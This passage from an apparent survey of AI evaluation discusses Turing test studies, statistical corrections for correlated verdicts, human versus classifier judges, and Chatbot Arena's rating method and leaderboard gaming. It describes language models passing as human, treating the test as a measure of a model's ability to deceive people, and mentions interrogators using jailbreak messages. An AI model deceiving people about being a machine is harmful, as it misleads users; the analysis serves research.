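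The calculation above assumes that the verdicts are independent. This is reasonable for the interrogators, because each met LLaMa with the persona only once, although one participant could be the human witness in several games. The assumption fails when researchers pool several verdicts from each judge. A judge who is careless or has a mistaken idea of chatbots will tend to repeat the same error, so a second verdict adds less information than one from a new judge.

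Suppose each judge gives m verdicts, and any two verdicts by the same judge have a correlation of r. The variance of the average is then larger than it would be with independent verdicts by the factor

1 + (m − 1)r

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of verdicts by it gives the number of independent verdicts that would be equally informative. If 100 judges give ten verdicts each and r is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, and the 1,000 verdicts are as informative as about 357 independent ones. They would be equivalent to 1,000 independent verdicts if r were 0, and to only 100 if r were 1, which would mean that each judge gave the same verdict every time. For a fixed number of games, recruiting more judges is better than asking each one for more verdicts.

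In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the systems together won 175 of 447 games against undergraduates (39%) and 304 of 576 against Prolific workers (53%). The gap is 14 points, with a standard error of 3.1 points if the verdicts are independent. Each participant gave about 3.6 verdicts. Even if the correlation between a participant's verdicts were fairly high (r = 0.3), the design effect would be only about 1.8. The standard error would then be 4.1 points, and the difference between the two groups would still be clear.

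### Tests without a time limit

Sharon Temtsin and colleagues got almost the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, where interrogators correctly identified the machine, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 three-party games. The games took place in a laboratory at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and had no time limit. The interrogator sat in a separate room with one laptop for each witness, practised with the chat program beforehand, and ended the game by putting notes marked "COMPUTER" and "HUMAN" on the laptops. Nobody took part in more than one game, so no interrogator's habits could influence several verdicts.

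They also played 37 games in which a man imitated a woman, because they read Turing as using the results of such games as the pass mark. Interrogators were right in 16 of them, or 43%, which is not significantly different from guessing. GPT-4-Turbo would therefore have failed by that standard as well as by the 50% rule.

A smaller three-party test had a similar result. Restrepo Echavarría arranged ten conversations of about seven minutes on WhatsApp, and the interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine. He took 0.98% as the model's chance of passing, but that figure is the probability of exactly nine correct answers out of ten if the interrogators were guessing. With only ten games, the result is also compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes the conclusion that the model fails.

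A test in Finland had no time limit either, but there the machine passed. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 judges try to tell ChatGPT 5.2 from a human in Finnish. They expected the model to fail because it had probably seen much less Finnish than English in training, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the formal language. In earlier games between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Each judge sent the same written question to a human and to the model, saw both answers together, and gave a provisional verdict before asking another. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

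| Test | Model and prompt | Time | Interrogators | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, first two experiments | GPT-4.5, slangy young persona | 5 minutes | 284 students and Prolific workers | 27% of 254 games |
| Jones and Bergen, third experiment | GPT-5, same persona | 15 minutes | 205 Prolific workers | 41% of 150 games |
| *A Rigorous Turing Test* | GPT-4-Turbo, student who writes formally | No limit, median 12 minutes | 37 members of one university | 97% of 37 games |
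| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2, casual persona written by the model | No limit, 30 to 100 minutes | 36 people from a university's participant list | 47% of 36 games |

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes. Consistent with this, LLaMa's win rate against Prolific workers was 65% in five-minute games and 56% in fifteen-minute games, but the difference has a standard error of about 6 points and may be due to chance. Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games were also longer than the median of 12 minutes that the Canterbury interrogators needed, and both models still passed. In Canterbury, four of the 74 games of both kinds ended within five minutes, and all four interrogators were right. The length of a game didn't significantly predict a correct answer, but the analysis had little chance of finding such an effect, because interrogators made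 only one error about the machine and could stop once they felt sure.

The model and the prompt are more likely explanations. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2. Its prompt called for frequent grammatical errors but also for formal language in answers of up to two sentences. Interrogators often take a formal style as a sign of AI. The prompt also included an instruction to wait before answering, but a language model can't delay its reply by writing text. Unless the chat program added a pause, quick replies may have revealed that the model was an AI.

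The players and setting probably mattered too. Jones and Bergen's interrogators identified GPT-4o without a persona in 79% of games and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, in 77%. The Canterbury interrogators recognised a modern language model more reliably than Jones and Bergen's recognised ELIZA. The Canterbury interrogators each played one supervised game with no time limit, whereas the online participants played repeated rounds for a fixed payment or course credit. Separating these explanations would require testing the same model with both prompts in the same laboratory, with and without a time limit.

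Temtsin and colleagues think their result may extend to other language models, and that several more generations of models may be needed before such a test is worth repeating. The pass in the Finnish study is evidence against this, but it is a weak pass. With 36 final verdicts and each undecided one counted as half right, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. Segersven and Henttonen had no equivalent of ELIZA to show that their judges could recognise a poor imitation. Their software also gave the model the length of the human's answer so that it could match it, which removed a clue for the judges.

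The Finnish judges also gave 178 provisional verdicts, about five each, which allow a rough estimate of r. I scored a correct verdict as 1, a wrong one as −1 and an undecided one as 0. The judges' averages had a standard deviation of 0.53, compared with about 0.42 expected from independent verdicts. The extra spread implies an r of roughly 0.2 and a design effect of about 1.8, so the 178 verdicts provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. Part of the correlation may come from the witnesses, since each judge kept the same pair throughout. Segersven and Henttonen avoided overstating their evidence by computing one score per judge for the main analysis.

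They also let the model write its own persona by describing the experiment to it and asking for a prompt that would make a language model credible as a human. It proposed a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details, sometimes avoids the question, and never writes lists or agrees too warmly. This is close to the persona Jones and Bergen had found by trial and error. The newer model could evidently work out much of what it takes to seem human, at least when asked to plan the persona before adopting it.

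### What interrogators asked and what gave the machine away

Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games mostly made conversation. In 61% of games they made small talk about the witness's day or personal details, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, such as the arithmetic and chess problems Turing imagined. In 19%, the interrogator asked whether the witness was human.

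Interrogators were most often right when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Few used either method, so their success may partly reflect the skill of the people who thought of them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Models are trained on many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind, so they can easily produce another.

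In the 2024 two-party test, by contrast, interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, more often than most interrogators. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the formats and models differed. But a question that exposes one model may not expose the next, so interrogators have to notice when an old method stops working.

Finnish judges cited colloquial Finnish as evidence that a witness was human in 23 of the 178 provisional verdicts. Two of those verdicts were correct, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. So the judges had noticed a real difference between the witnesses, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it because they believed that a language model could not write as people speak. In earlier games where people imitated other people, language had been the most reliable clue. Finnish judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal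 life, such as memories and tastes. They also did better when they tested known weaknesses of language models, though the evidence for that method fell just short of statistical significance.

Style was also the most common reason in Jones and Bergen's experiments, where interrogators cited it in 27% of games. They cited the flow of the conversation in another 23%, and many said they had only a gut feeling. Verdicts tended to be more accurate when the interrogator noticed how directly a witness handled questions, or recognised a human by something the witness didn't know.

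A high score can hardly be a direct measure of intelligence if not knowing things helps to identify the human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, and that people now regard social behaviour as harder for machines to imitate than reasoning. Jones and Bergen also consider the test a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive people about what it is. It is a more valid measure of this than any questionnaire about chatbots, because it shows whether the interrogator actually forms the false belief. Outside an experiment, people are usually less alert to the possibility that they are talking to a machine, so they may be deceived even more often.

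### Expert and practised interrogators

All these results come from ordinary people, as Turing intended. Temtsin and colleagues even kept anyone from computer science or philosophy out of the games with the machine. It is less clear how well a skilled interrogator would do.

Knowing about language models seems to help judges only a little. Participants in the 2023 public test who said they knew more about language models were somewhat more accurate, but Jones and Bergen found no such effect in 2024 and no consistent effect in the later experiments. These studies relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge, which may not measure the specific knowledge that the Finnish judges lacked.

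The evidence on practice is also mixed. In the 2023 test, interrogators became more accurate as they played more games. In the later three-party experiments, the number of games made a difference only in the Prolific group. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* reports that accuracy fell from round to round. Rahimov and colleagues suspect that people who had just identified one system expected the next to behave the same way. Players also received no feedback, so they could not learn which of their methods worked.

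Expertise in the subject of the conversation may be more useful. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 test among rock climbers, in which the model was good at climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying interrogators for correct answers, and letting them practise with feedback. They also published their transcripts, so others can show the same conversations to different judges. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turned 557 pairs of these transcripts into a fixed benchmark for machines.

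## Human and machine judges compared on the same imitation tests

When a machine fools an interrogator, giving the same material to another kind of judge helps show whether the imitation was good or the interrogator missed something. If a simple program can tell the machine's answers from human ones, the answers contained clues that people overlooked.

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine judges in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems in three language tasks and three vision tasks, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026, but most of the systems date from 2022 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues call the tests "Turing-like" because, in nearly all of them, the judge read or watched a finished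 answer and couldn't question the person or AI system that produced it.

### Judging captions and lists of objects

In the captioning task, people and AI systems wrote one-sentence captions for the same 1,000 pictures. For a picture of a pier, one person wrote "a woman with an umbrella walking on a pier". A system called OFA produced "a person walking on a dock with an umbrella", and Microsoft's system produced "a person on a swing". In each trial, a judge saw a picture with one caption and decided whether a human or a machine had written it. Half of the captions came from people. Each judge saw 40 pictures and was not told which answers were right.

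The judges recognised 67% of the human captions and 46% of the machine captions. Zhang and colleagues combine the two figures in a score they call imitation detectability:

½ × (p(H|H) + p(M|M))

The score is the average of p(H|H), the share of human answers that judges call human, and p(M|M), the share of machine answers that they call machine. Averaging stops a judge from scoring well by calling everything human. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the judges are always right. Judges scored 0.57 on the captions. They mistook 63% of the captions by BLIP, the best imitator, for human ones, compared with 40% of those by ClipCap.

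In one vision task, people and systems had to name three things in a photograph. For a picture of a train, a person answered "track, train, tree", while Amazon's system answered "train, transportation, vehicle". The person named other things in the scene, and the system added two categories that a train belongs to. Judges recognised 53% of the human answers and 63% of the machine answers, for a score of 0.58. Facebook's Detectron fooled the judges in 49% of trials. According to Zhang and colleagues, it often picked the three most prominent objects, as people do.

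Carelessness probably doesn't explain these results. The judges usually caught deliberately absurd answers, such as a caption made of one repeated word, and people tested in the laboratory did about as well as those recruited online. Groups with different levels of education did not differ significantly, whereas the students and online workers in Jones and Bergen's games did. A group of 33 AI experts was better at recognising machine answers in the language tasks, but no better at recognising human ones. Other tests have also found people only modestly accurate. Lancaster University's *Original editions* (2026) reports 139,152 judgements from public tests with writing, speech and singing, in which mean accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 69.8%.

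### How the machine judges worked

The main AI judges were support vector machines, a type of classifier much older and simpler than a language model. To judge a caption, a language model first converts it into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that is similar for similar texts. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The verdict is "human" if the total is above zero and "machine" otherwise. The classifier is trained on captions labelled with their true source, and a procedure sets the weights to separate the two groups as cleanly as possible on either side of zero. Zhang and colleagues divided the captions into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been tested on once. The classifier was therefore never tested on a caption it had been trained on, although it had been trained on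 others by the same systems.

| Task | People: human / machine answers recognised | Average | Classifier: human / machine answers recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% / 46% | 57% | 72% / 83% | 78% |
| Word associations | 58% / 47% | 53% | 97% / 91% | 94% |
| Conversations | 66% / 47% | 57% | 65% / 67% | 66% |
| Naming objects | 53% / 63% | 58% | 90% / 72% | 81% |
| Eye movements | 63% / 50% | 57% | 79% / 80% | 80% |

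People did better than the classifier only in the sixth task, naming the main colour of a picture. The caption classifier had no access to the pictures and relied entirely on the wording of the captions. In the conversation task, people read the exchange, while the classifier received single sentences. The chatbot Blenderbot was the hardest for people to recognise and the easiest for the classifier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people attend to the conversation as a whole and miss statistical patterns within sentences.

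However, the classifiers had some advantages. In the word-association task, a person or system responds to one word with another, such as "nice" for "memorable". Three of the five systems chose a word whose embedding was close to that of the cue. The classifiers measured the distance between the two words with the same three kinds of embedding, and a classifier using a system's own embedding recognised that system's answers almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues pooled the verdicts of three classifiers to reduce this bias, but some of it must remain in the 94% figure. In the eye-movement task, judges watched circles move over a picture to show where a person or program had looked, which few people have any experience of doing. When the researchers placed someone's eye movements over the wrong picture, judges did no better than chance.

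The classifiers also had far more practice. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues told people after each practice trial whether they were right, and trained new classifiers on the same small number of examples (40 in most tasks and 16 for conversations). People then did better than the classifiers on captions and colours, the classifiers did better on word associations, objects and eye movements, and the two were about equal on conversations. The classifier's large lead on captions therefore depended on having many labelled examples. Feedback gave people only a slight improvement, which was not statistically significant.

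### Judging systems missing from the training data

A classifier may learn patterns specific to certain systems instead of a general difference between people and machines. To check this, Zhang and colleagues left one system out of the training data and tested the classifier on that system's answers. In a harder test, they trained it on one system and tested it on all the others. Accuracy fell in both tests. The classifiers were still more accurate than people on captions and word associations, but slightly less accurate on conversations.

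This is encouraging for detecting systems similar to those already known, but it is weaker evidence about models released several years later, because the systems left out were mostly as old as the ones used for training. Newer models may be harder to recognise. When GPT-4o did all six tasks, its detectability by human judges ranged from 0.44 to 0.56. The lowest score was for naming objects, where judges did worse than chance. Anyone who relies on a trained detector would need to keep testing it on new models, and Zhang and colleagues expect an arms race between imitators and detectors.

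They also asked ChatGPT to judge without labelled examples. It did worse than people on captions, slightly better on word associations, and better in all three vision tasks. The comparison was not quite equal, because ChatGPT often received several answers to the same item together, such as seven captions of one picture, while people judged them one at a time. That can't explain its largest advantage, on eye movements, because it judged those sequences one at a time. On conversations it did poorly until the prompt included one labelled example. It then recognised 59% of the humans and 56% of the machines.

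### Seven chatbots as interrogators

Two days after Zhang and colleagues published their study, Agarwal (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* that seven chatbots acting as judges had identified only three AI participants in 98 tests, which looks like the opposite result. The original paper, *When machines judge humanness*, describes 238 tests in all, so the other 140 presumably had human participants. The judges included ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each made up its own questions, asked a hidden participant up to ten of them, then gave a verdict.

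Three out of 98 is a detection rate of about 3%. Even if the chatbots had recognised every human, their score on Zhang and colleagues' measure would have been ½ × (1 + 0.03), or about 0.52. A tendency to answer "human" could explain the low detection rate, but a lenient judge who could tell AI participants from real people would still rate the people as more likely to be human. The chatbots instead gave AI participants an average probability of 0.88 of being human, compared with 0.78 for real people.

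One possible explanation is that the chatbots relied on the same kind of questions about feelings and experiences that had been of little use to human interrogators in Jones and Bergen's three-party games. The chatbots asked most often about emotions, memory and behaviour, and they usually justified their verdicts by how authentic the participant's personality or emotions seemed.

The difference in training probably matters most. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers learned from many labelled answers from the systems they would judge, whereas the chatbots had to rely on a general idea of how people and machines write. ChatGPT improved after a single labelled conversation, which fits this explanation. But training can't be the whole reason, because ChatGPT also beat people in the vision tasks without any examples.

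The tasks also differed. Small regularities are easier to find in thousands of short answers to the same kind of question than in interviews that each develop differently. The seven-chatbot study's material was also harder to judge, because captioning systems describe pictures without trying to pass for a person, and many of Zhang and colleagues' systems were years older than the models in that study. A useful next experiment would be to train a classifier on labelled interviews from the seven-chatbot study and test it on interviews with other models.

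Being able to ask questions probably didn't hurt the chatbots, since it generally helps judges. In *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues gave transcripts of earlier Turing tests to new human judges and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both the people and the models were less accurate than the interrogators who had held the conversations, and they did worse than chance overall. The chatbots in the later study apparently didn't ask good questions.

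Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 through a phone app. The judges were right in all ten conversations, but ten correct verdicts are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 69%. In three of the conversations the human was pretending to be an AI, and GPT-3.5 sometimes identified itself as an AI. In 188 further trials using a Llama 3 model with its safeguards disabled, the judges made mistakes, though they did better in longer conversations.

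### Why imitation and performance need separate scores

A system that gives better answers is not necessarily a better imitator. Zhang and colleagues tested this only with captions, for which automated quality scores exist. One score, BLEU, measures how many words and phrases a caption shares with reference captions written by people. Another, CIDEr, gives more weight to phrases that are unusual in descriptions of other pictures. Zhang and colleagues found little correlation between either score and how easily human judges recognised a system's captions as machine-written. BLIP, for example, was a better imitator than GIT despite having lower caption scores.

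This may be surprising, since both automated scores reward similarity to human writing. But a caption can share most of its words with the references and still contain a phrase no person would use. A caption can also be wrong but humanlike, as when a person and a machine both call a half-hidden dog a wolf.

The evidence is thin because the comparison included only nine captioning systems. A correlation of zero among nine systems is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.66 to 0.66. Zhang and colleagues' examples show that the two rankings can differ, but not that they are unrelated. The result also may not hold for other tasks.

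Even so, the scores for accuracy and human likeness should appear separately. A blind person using a captioning system needs accurate descriptions, whether or not they sound human. A user simulator should make the mistakes and omissions that real users make. An accurate system with an odd style and an inaccurate one that writes like a person could have the same average score, so readers couldn't use the average to tell which was suitable.

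### How a guess about the source affects a quality rating

Separate scores are not enough if judges' guesses about the source influence their quality ratings. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) gave people justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by humans and some by language models. Participants guessed the source of each justification and said how much they agreed with it. They identified the source more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time.

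Participants did not prefer the human justifications overall, and in particularly difficult moral cases they preferred the machine-written ones. But they were less likely to agree with a text if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not that belief was correct. Length, typing errors, the use of "I" and cost-benefit language, such as references to lives saved, affected both their guesses about authorship and their agreement. Participants tended to disagree with cost-benefit reasoning, possibly because they expected it from an AI.

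Part of this connection may run the other way, since people who dislike an argument may be quicker to attribute it to a machine. Researchers could separate the two effects by randomly labeling the same text as written by a person or an AI and comparing how people rate it.

If judges do give lower ratings to text they believe an AI wrote, hiding the source will not make a comparison fair, because they will guess. Suppose two chatbots give equally good advice, and readers take one point off whenever they suspect an AI. If they suspect the first chatbot in 70% of cases and the second in 40%, the first will score 0.3 points lower on average. Its developer could close the gap by making the text look more human, without improving the advice.

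*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* describes a way to reduce this problem. A representative sample of US adults compared ten pairs of moral evaluations, each with one passage by a person and one by a language model. They first answered questions such as which passage was more virtuous and which they agreed with more, on the understanding that people had written both. The researchers then revealed that a computer was involved and asked participants to identify the source. This order keeps the question about AI from influencing the quality ratings, but participants could still suspect a machine on their own.

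## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by users' votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask two AI models a question and vote for the better answer without knowing which models they are judging. The research organisation LMSYS launched it in 2023. The site was later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena.

Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million users a month, who have contributed over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that consumers, investors and AI companies treat Arena's ranking as a credible sign of a model's quality. A high rank is therefore worth money. The site has also become a business, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

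### How a vote works

A visitor types any prompt, and two answers appear side by side under the labels "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for Model A, Model B, a tie, or "both are bad". As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote.

The design resembles a three-party Turing test. The visitor makes up the questions, can follow up on a weak answer, and compares two hidden players. However, both players are machines, and the visitor looks for the better answer instead of the more human one, so a model gains nothing by imitating human weaknesses such as typing errors or poor maths.

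The organisers of a Turing test know which participant is the machine, so they can check the judges' answers, but Arena has no such check on its votes. If a visitor asks for the highest safe dose of a painkiller and prefers a confident but wrong answer, that vote counts as much as any other. Lee and colleagues' crossword players may have made a similar mistake when they rated a fluent model as the most helpful. In July 2026 Arena added a leaderboard that takes into account factual accuracy as well as votes.

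Voters have one advantage over outside graders: they usually wrote the prompt and know what they wanted. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) also found in *Chatbot Arena* that the crowd's votes agreed well with expert raters' votes. But people vote soon after reading an answer, often before they can find out whether its advice works.

### From votes to ratings

A model's share of wins would be a poor basis for a ranking, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians also apply to sports. Each AI model has a rating R, and its chance of winning a vote depends only on how far its rating is above or below its opponent's:

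P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, and A's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%. If A is 11 points ahead, its chance is about 52%. A program searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Many people call these ratings Elo scores, after the chess system that uses the same scale. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, point out that Elo gives more weight to recent games, whereas the Bradley-Terry model ignores when a vote took place.

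The formula can also compare models that have never been paired in a vote. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, A is 200 points above C and should beat it in 76%.

A rating based on few votes is imprecise. Near an even match, one rating point changes the chance of winning by about 0.144 percentage points, and the standard error of a win rate from n votes is about 50/√n percentage points. The standard error of the rating is therefore roughly 347/√n points, which is 10 points after 1,200 votes and 2 points after 27,000. The true error is probably somewhat larger, because one visitor can cast many votes, and those votes are not independent, like repeated verdicts in a Turing test.

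The leading models' ratings are so close that small errors matter. In IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, the leader in early September was rated 1507 ± 5, and all of the top ten were rated at least 1492. By the formula, the leader would win at most about 52% of votes against the model in tenth place and about 54% against the one in twentieth, which was rated 1482. A reader who sees only the ranks could easily imagine a much larger difference.

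*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that a few votes can decide which model ranks first. Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the data, put one version of GPT-4 above another. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model. Such upsets affect ratings more than expected results do, but two votes among tens of thousands can reverse an order only when the ratings are almost equal.

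### What the formula assumes

The Bradley-Terry model puts all models on a single scale of quality. If one model is better at programming and another at Korean, their order depends on how many visitors ask about each. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian could have moved up during that time without improving. Arena also publishes rankings for particular subjects and occupations, which are more useful to someone with a specific need but are based on fewer votes.

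Voters' standards can change too, as the title of *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* suggests. The ratings come only from comparisons between models, so they can't show this. If people became equally dissatisfied with every model, more of them might press "both are bad", but the ratings would stay the same.

The formula also needs a fair sample of comparisons that connects all the models. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, with one model much better at the second kind than the first. When they withdrew that model halfway through, just as the second kind became common, the ranking changed. On Chatbot Arena itself, they found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, while the official list of retired models included only 47.

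According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has given less weight to frequent model pairings since July 2025. This stops those pairings from dominating the ratings, but models that visitors no longer see still get no votes on new kinds of prompts.

Finally, the votes have to reflect what people think of the answers. Both dishonest voting and irrelevant influences on honest voters break this assumption.

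### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters tend to favour long answers and answers with headings, bullet points and bold text, so a developer could raise a model's rating by making it write more, even if the extra text is useless. Future AGI, a vendor of AI evaluation tools, lists length and formatting among the site's main biases, along with a shortage of voters outside the English-speaking world and Europe.

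Arena's style adjustment adds terms for these features to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length as the only feature, the formula becomes

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (R_A − R_B)/174 + c × d

where p is A's chance of winning and d is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. The program estimates c, the effect of length, together with the ratings. The number 174 only converts rating points to the logarithmic scale.

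Suppose A wins 57% of its votes against B, which would put it 49 points ahead without the adjustment. A's answers have 300 words and B's have 100, so d is 200/400, or 0.5. If c is 0.4, length contributes 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, or about 35 points, which leaves an adjusted gap of 14 points. The program can separate length from the model's other qualities because lengths vary from prompt to prompt. If A's advantage shrinks when B writes as much as A, length probably accounts for part of the advantage.

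This correction of human judgement is automated. The program estimates how people would have voted if the answers had been equally long and formatted the same way, without anyone rereading the answers or asking voters why they chose as they did.

The estimate may remove too much. A set of instructions may be longer because it includes a step that the other answer leaves out, and the program can count voters' approval of that step as a preference for length. Researchers would have to show people the same content at different lengths to separate the two. The adjustment can also remove too little because it covers only the features on its list, so flattery or a cheerful tone still raises the rating if voters like it.

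An estimate of how style affects votes on one kind of task may not hold for another. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes on web-search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it returned the search leaderboard to the unadjusted formula while it investigated. *DSArena* (2026) applies blind voting to data-analysis reports and also collects voters' reasons and objective features of the reports, which makes it easier to learn what people were responding to.

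In May 2026 Arena added two more corrections of the same kind. It had begun turning a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through. In those comparisons, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. The correction for position is safe, because an answer's position doesn't affect its quality. The correction for company is less certain, because a model from the same company might actually continue the conversation better.

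### Private testing before a release

Developers can test an unreleased model on the site under an anonymous label. Arena gives them the score privately, and they decide whether to release the model. Singh and colleagues investigated this practice using records of two million contests between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of them worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper. To identify the developers of anonymous models, they collected contests from January to March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. This method can attribute some models to the wrong developer.

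"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories in the weeks before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Another 16 Meta variants were on the leaderboard for questions about images. A developer with 27 scores could publish only the highest, and readers would not know that it was the best of many attempts.

Singh and colleagues describe the practice as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. The operators reply in *LMArena's Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants if the site had room. They add that Cohere itself had tested nine models in early 2025. However, a large company can still make more use of this policy because it has more variants to test and more staff to learn from the results.

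Access to data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of contests, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from the small company Reka. LMArena says it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them.

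The two sides also gave very different figures for open models, mostly because they defined "open" differently. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8%, which covers only fully open-source models, and gave its own as 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' latest estimate is 8.9%, which rises to 38.6% when open-weight models are included, close to LMArena's figure.

### Picking the best of several scores

Suppose a developer submits ten identical copies of a model, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. By chance, some copies will be rated too high and others too low. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the highest-rated copy will score about 15 points too high. This overestimate grows with the number of copies and shrinks with the number of votes.

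| Identical copies tested | Average bonus with an error of 10 points (about 1,200 votes each) | Average bonus with an error of 6.3 points (3,000 votes each) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tried the smallest version of this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlap. The 17-point gap is only slightly more than one standard error of the difference, so it is ordinary chance, but a developer who can publish the higher score still benefits from it.

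Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but their paper gives it as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width was arbitrary but determines the result. LMArena's own simulation, which started from real votes, produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to the 14 points in the table and far below both figures in the paper.

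The bonus also fades after release, because new votes aren't subject to the same selection. If the published rating combines 3,000 pre-release votes with 3,000 new ones, a bonus of 11 points falls to about 5.5. After 27,000 new votes, it is about 1 point. The bonus matters most around a launch, when a company is most eager to announce a high rank. Eleven points change the expected share of wins by less than two percentage points, but in September 2026 they would have made up most of the gap between tenth place and first.

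Hays and colleagues show that a company can gain this advantage without secrecy, because each copy it releases publicly is another chance at first place. They propose that developers rank their own models in advance. If the votes produce a different order, every model in the conflict gets the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company ranks copy 1 above copy 2, and copy 1 scores 1495 while copy 2 scores 1510. Both then receive 1495. If the scores are the other way round, copy 1 keeps its 1510. The second copy brings no benefit, because in both cases copy 1 gets the score it would have had alone.

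### Variants tuned to voters' taste

Real variants are rarely identical. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so at least part of it is probably real. In that case, new votes would confirm the higher rating rather than lower it.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the site's operators, draws this distinction and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is a good defence if the winning variant gives more correct or more useful answers, but it fails if the variant wins because its answers are longer, friendlier or more flattering. The extra votes are still genuine, so collecting more of them will not reveal the problem.

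Llama 4 is the best-known example. In April 2025 it emerged that Meta had earned its high place on the leaderboard with a different version from the one it had released to the public. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), that Meta had customised that version for human preference. Private testing can help a developer find such a variant, but the rating also misled readers because it belonged to a model they couldn't download.

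Developers can also train on the site's data. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with none, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as judge. Against a Llama model of similar size, the three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons. Their scores on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so training on Arena data had not made them better at exam questions.

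LMArena points out that no person voted in this experiment, so it can't show how far a model would rise on the actual leaderboard. The flat MMLU score also doesn't prove that the improvement was superficial. People on Arena ask for emails, code and explanations, and a model may get better at these without learning more of the facts MMLU tests. The experiment does show that data from the site helps models with the kind of prompts people enter there, so companies with more of this data have an advantage.

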